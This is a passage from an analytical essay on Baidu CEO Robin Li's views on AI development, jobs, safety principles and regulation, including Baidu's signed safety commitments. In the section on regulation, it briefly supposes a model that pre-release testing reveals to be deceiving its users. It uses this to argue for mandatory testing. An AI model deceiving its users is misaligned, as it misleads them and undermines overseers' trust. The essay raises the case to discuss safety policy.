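Li's view is therefore most defensible as a division of labour, in which a few companies improve general models and many more work out how to use them. Putting applications first is good advice for most businesses, but it gives the model developers little reason to stop, because the other businesses depend on their models.

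### Baidu's interest in the argument

Li's view is convenient for Baidu. He told Campbell that the company "probably cannot match" what Google and OpenAI invest in training models, so Baidu has good reason to say that the race to build them is unimportant. Baidu also sells the kind of applications he recommends, and 财新网's *百度李彦宏：企业应围绕AI重新设计组织形态* (2026) connects his emphasis on reorganising companies with Baidu's push to find users for its agents.

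But this explains at most why Li makes the argument, which could be sound whatever his motives. Other people can check company accounts to see whether adopters' profits are rising. The laboratories that say AGI is close also have an interest, since they need investors to fund it, and that is no reason to dismiss their evidence either.

The timing also counts against the idea that Li is only making excuses. He began telling people to focus on applications in early 2023, when Baidu had an early lead among Chinese chatbot companies. The advice suited Baidu then too, but for a different reason, because if other companies stopped training models, more of them would build on ERNIE. Baidu's position has since weakened while his argument has stayed much the same, which suggests that he believes it.

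Li's interest does matter where readers have only Baidu's word for something, such as the value of a million agent tasks a week. 财新网 reported that Baidu's revenue fell 4% year on year in the second quarter of 2026, as AI search continued to hold back advertising. The fall is weak evidence about whether Li's reorganization works, because AI is disrupting Baidu's main business at the same time. But it does mean that Baidu is not yet proof that a company following his advice will earn more.

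## How Li weighs AI's risks against its benefits

At VivaTech in May 2024, Li said AGI was more than ten years away. "The fear is that AI technology isn't improving fast enough," he said, according to Yicai Global. KrASIA's *Baidu CEO Robin Li urges faster AI development at Paris tech event* contrasts him with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who said in October 2023 that AI would develop very fast and that "the negatives are quite profound".

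Li had made a broader version of the claim a year earlier at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, where he said that the uncertainty of innovation was less dangerous than the risks of carrying on out of habit and inventing nothing. Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li Says AI Cannot Replace Humans* quotes him calling those risks "the biggest threat to humanity", and *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC* (Ma, 2023) reports the remark similarly.

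### A France of eight billion workers

In Paris, Li used the example of France, which he said had "probably 80 million people". By his formula of productivity times population, France would produce a hundred times as much if it could do the work of eight billion people. France actually has about 68 million people, so the multiple would be nearly 120.

The arithmetic is fine, but it depends on AI being able to do every kind of work. Suppose a tenth of all work still needs a person, and the economy needs the different kinds of work in fixed proportions. If every French worker moved into that tenth, output could rise at most tenfold, however much AI the country had. Output could rise a hundredfold only if no more than 1% of the work needed a person.

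Workers also need equipment. A common rule of thumb in economics is that output rises with the two-thirds power of labour and the one-third power of capital (machines, buildings and so on). With a hundred times the labour and no extra capital, French output would rise by a factor of 100^(2/3), or about 22. France could build more capital over time, but that would use some of the new output, as would the chips and electricity to run the AI. Companies would use AI workers only where they produced more than they cost.

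Finally, there has to be demand for all this. French households would not eat a hundred times as many meals, so they would spend the money on other things, including some that only people can provide. GDP could also understate the benefit. It measures goods and services at market prices, so if AI made legal advice almost free, people might get much more of it while its contribution to GDP fell.

Li's argument would hold even if the increase were much smaller than a hundredfold. An economy growing at 2% a year takes 35 years to double, so AI that doubled French output would add as much as 35 years of growth at that rate. This is the best argument for his impatience, and a good one, especially for countries with ageing populations.

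Whether slow progress is the main thing to fear depends on what a delay would achieve. If AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next hundred years, a one-year delay would lose 1% of the total, while a catastrophe that permanently ended human control could lose nearly all of it. On those assumptions, the delay is worthwhile if it makes such a catastrophe at least one percentage point less likely. This calculation leaves out people who would die during that year of diseases AI could have cured. A delay also might not make AI safer if careless developers used it to catch up with careful ones. Still, the comparison that matters is between the benefits a delay would lose and the risk it would remove. In Tianjin, Li instead compared innovation with stagnation, which few people who worry about AI want.

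### Jobs

In the France example, a country gains workers. Li did not say what would happen to its existing workers, whom employers could replace with the same AI.

Li has usually been relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. In September 2018 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that he was not very worried about mass unemployment, because earlier technological revolutions had replaced many workers but also created new industries. He said that people who know little about AI may struggle to imagine the new jobs, but that this doesn't limit how many there will be. He did expect many companies to fail because they adopted AI too slowly. A transcript appears in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*. In Tianjin in 2023 he again said he was not worried about jobs.

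By November 2025 Li had conceded to Campbell that AI would put pressure on employment in the near term, and that "we need to find ways to handle this". He said Americans talk about a universal basic income, whereas people in China talk about new kinds of work such as data labelling, in which workers tag images, text or recordings so that AI systems can learn from them. Baidu has helped many cities set up labelling centres, which employ thousands of people.

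Labelling work would offset only a small part of the job losses that AI may cause. China has more than 700 million workers, and AI can increasingly do the labelling itself. Demand may shift towards experts, such as doctors who check a model's diagnoses, but that would not help most people who lose clerical jobs.

Li's historical argument is better than his example. Past machines did eventually create more work for people, but people could still do things those machines couldn't. An AI as smart as a human could learn many of the new jobs as well as the old ones. Li's optimism about employment is therefore more convincing if AGI is far off, as he believes, than in the future he described for France.

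### What Li means by safety

In the Shanghai speech, Li also set out four principles of AI ethics. The highest is that AI must be safe and controllable. The other three are that AI should give people more equal access to technology, help them learn and grow instead of replacing or surpassing them, and bring them more freedom and possibilities. He repeated all four in Baidu's environmental and social report for 2022, according to MarTech Series' *Baidu’s 2022 ESG Report Highlights “Safe and Controllable” as Highest Principle*.

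Two months after the speech, Li told The Beijing News that the highest principle means not harming customers' lives or assets and protecting their privacy, according to a translation by the China Media Project. The Chinese word he used, 安全, covers both safety and security. His explanation is more ordinary than the worry about AI escaping human control that "controllable" might suggest.

The third principle is hard to reconcile with the France example. AI that does the work of billions might not replace anyone in a country short of workers, but it would surely surpass people at many things.

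In March 2019 Li also told China's top political advisory body that the country was a leader in AI but had only just begun to discuss its ethics. He asked for government-led research, more responsibility for leading companies and more international exchange. The danger he described was leaks of personal data, according to Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019). His 2021 proposals mostly called for wider use of technology, including self-driving cars and smart devices for elderly care. Beijing Review's *Baidu CEO on how technology is changing the world* (2021) records one request for tighter supervision, also concerning data security.

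Li seems never to have discussed existential risk at length in public, with the possible exception of the singularity chapter in his 2017 book, but he has heard the case for worrying about it. Liu's *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (2015) reported that Li hosted a session with Bill Gates and Elon Musk at the Boao Forum on 29 March 2015. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy and containing it is hard. He told Li that people should put "vastly more effort" into AI safety than into advancing AI, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), published by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

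Gates recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. He argued that once software could turn experience into knowledge as people do, it would pass human level almost immediately, because computers have more memory and can share what they learn. 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) reports his reasoning at some length but includes no reply from Li, who was asking the questions.

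The most likely explanation for Li's silence is that he thinks the danger is far off. He expects AGI after 2034 at the earliest, so he has less reason to talk about losing control of it. There is still reason to prepare now, since safety research and international agreements could also take more than ten years.

### Zhang Yaqin's different view

Zhang Yaqin (also written Zhang Ya-Qin), Baidu's president from 2014 to 2019, has been much more outspoken than Li about AI's risks. When Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, an international group of companies and nonprofits, in October 2018, he said that safety should not be an afterthought, which was still close to Li's position. In June 2023, when he was at Tsinghua University, he hosted a discussion of AI's risks with Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development that year. Tsinghua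 AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023) covers the event.

That October, Zhang and three other scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, convened a three-day meeting on AI safety in England. Zhang signed the joint statement, which Tsinghua AIR, the institute he founded, published in Chinese. The signatories said the world needs to coordinate to keep uncontrolled frontier AI (the most advanced systems) from posing intolerable risks to humanity. They also said governments, especially those of leading AI countries, were responsible for preventing the worst outcomes and curbing reckless competition.

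Zhang knew Baidu's technology and business as well as almost anyone, so familiarity with the industry does not by itself lead someone to Li's view. Zhang also no longer had a company to run, which made it easier for him to call for restraint, but neither fact shows whether he or Li is right.

### Half a step behind

Campbell asked Li whether the United States should follow China and regulate AI properly. Li said he would be "very careful about that". He thinks there should be guardrails, but he doesn't expect regulators to understand the technology better than the developers of foundation models. He wants regulators to stay "a half step back", watch how AI evolves and then write the right rules. He considers rules that get ahead of the technology a "speed bump for innovation".

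Li had already taken this position at a forum in Shandong in June 2023, when he called for comprehensive legal frameworks and ethical standards, along with room to experiment and correct mistakes (China Daily, 2023).

This view has some merit. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them later. Officials who write detailed rules early may regulate the wrong thing, and the rules can be hard to remove.

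But China does not regulate AI the way Li advises. He told Campbell that in the United States a company may run a self-driving car unless a rule forbids it, whereas in China it may not until a rule allows it. Developers of foundation models often need permission too. In those cases the Chinese government acts before the product is released, and Li runs a large AI company under that system.

Li recalled that in 2023 many American opinion leaders called AI very dangerous and wanted to delay foundation models by six months, but that "nothing really happened in China". The signatories of the open letter he presumably meant, including Musk, wanted a pause of at least six months only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Baidu could have kept improving a weaker model throughout. Li also left out a delay in China. Baidu launched ERNIE Bot in March 2023 but did not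 open it to the general public until the end of August, while the government was working out its rules for such services. That delay was nearly as long as the proposed pause, although it held up the release of a model, not the development of new ones.

In July 2023 the government also made Baidu a leader of the national task force on standards for large language models. Li told TIME that the group's mood had "morphed into a more build-than-regulate mindset", which he plainly welcomed. Consulting developers makes sense if they know more than officials, but it also lets companies influence the rules that will bind them. It works best when officials also hear from experts who don't sell AI.

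### When waiting is too late

Li's rule works for mistakes that start small and can be corrected. A robotaxi crash can do terrible harm to the people involved, but the city can still suspend the fleet, find the fault and change the rules. Li's rule fails if the first serious mistake is irreversible. Regulation can't undo a pandemic after AI has helped someone make the pathogen, and a government that has lost control of an AI system may be unable to regulate it.

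Regulators can also act first without knowing more than developers. Aviation authorities know less about a new aircraft than its manufacturer does, so they make the manufacturer show that it is safe before it carries passengers. A government could make AI developers test for a few extreme dangers and hold back any model that fails. But AI testing is much less mature than aircraft testing, and a poor test could block harmless models or give false confidence in dangerous ones. This is a good reason to keep early rules few and narrow, but not to delay them until after a disaster.

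The half-step rule works better for less extreme dangers. Suppose criminals start using AI agents to carry out familiar cyberattacks faster and more cheaply. Organizations already know many of the defences, such as installing security updates promptly, so a government could probably watch the attacks for a while before writing new rules.

Even then, if a developer had let anyone download its model, the government could not recall that open model once the attackers had copies. Any restriction on releasing such a model has to come before the release, so acting half a step behind is too late to restrict it.

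Or suppose that a developer tests a new model before release, finds that it deceives its users, and holds it back. Li could fairly point out that the developer found the fault using knowledge that a regulator would probably have lacked. But it found the fault only because it tested the model before release. If it had adopted Li's advice to regulators as its own policy, it would have released the model and watched what happened. A company under more financial pressure might release the model anyway or never run the test, and a legal duty to test would matter most for developers tempted to skip it.

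### What Baidu has signed

Besides joining the Partnership on AI, Baidu belonged to an industry league that backed the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019). Li has talked most about risks to personal data. In July 2026, Baidu was among the first companies to sign a pact on how AI agents handle such data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

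The promises most relevant to advanced AI are in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which Baidu and 16 other Chinese companies voluntarily signed that December. The companies agreed to set up safety teams, to have experts attack their models to find weaknesses before each release or update, and to tell the public about their models' limitations. They also promised research into "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

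Baidu did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer that did, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). MiniMax and 01.ai joined the following February (MLex, 2025). Singer finds the Chinese and Seoul commitments similar in many ways, but the Seoul signatories also agreed to identify red lines and decide what to do if a model crossed them. He suggests that the Chinese government, which wanted AI to lift the economy, may have found red lines too restrictive. He also thinks the Chinese commitments carry particular weight because a state-backed think tank announced them and earlier pledges of this kind led to regulation.

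Federated Hermes, one of Baidu's investors, has raised a similar point with the company. Baidu set up a technology ethics committee in October 2023, according to SCMP's *Baidu names JD.com CEO as independent director and sets up ethics committee*, and published a set of AI ethics measures in August 2024. Federated Hermes' *Baidu* (2025) welcomes both, but says the investor suggested adding "no-go" areas, meaning uses of AI with unacceptable risk. Li's four principles contain no such list, and ranking safety first commits Baidu to very little until the company says which risks would make it hold back a product.
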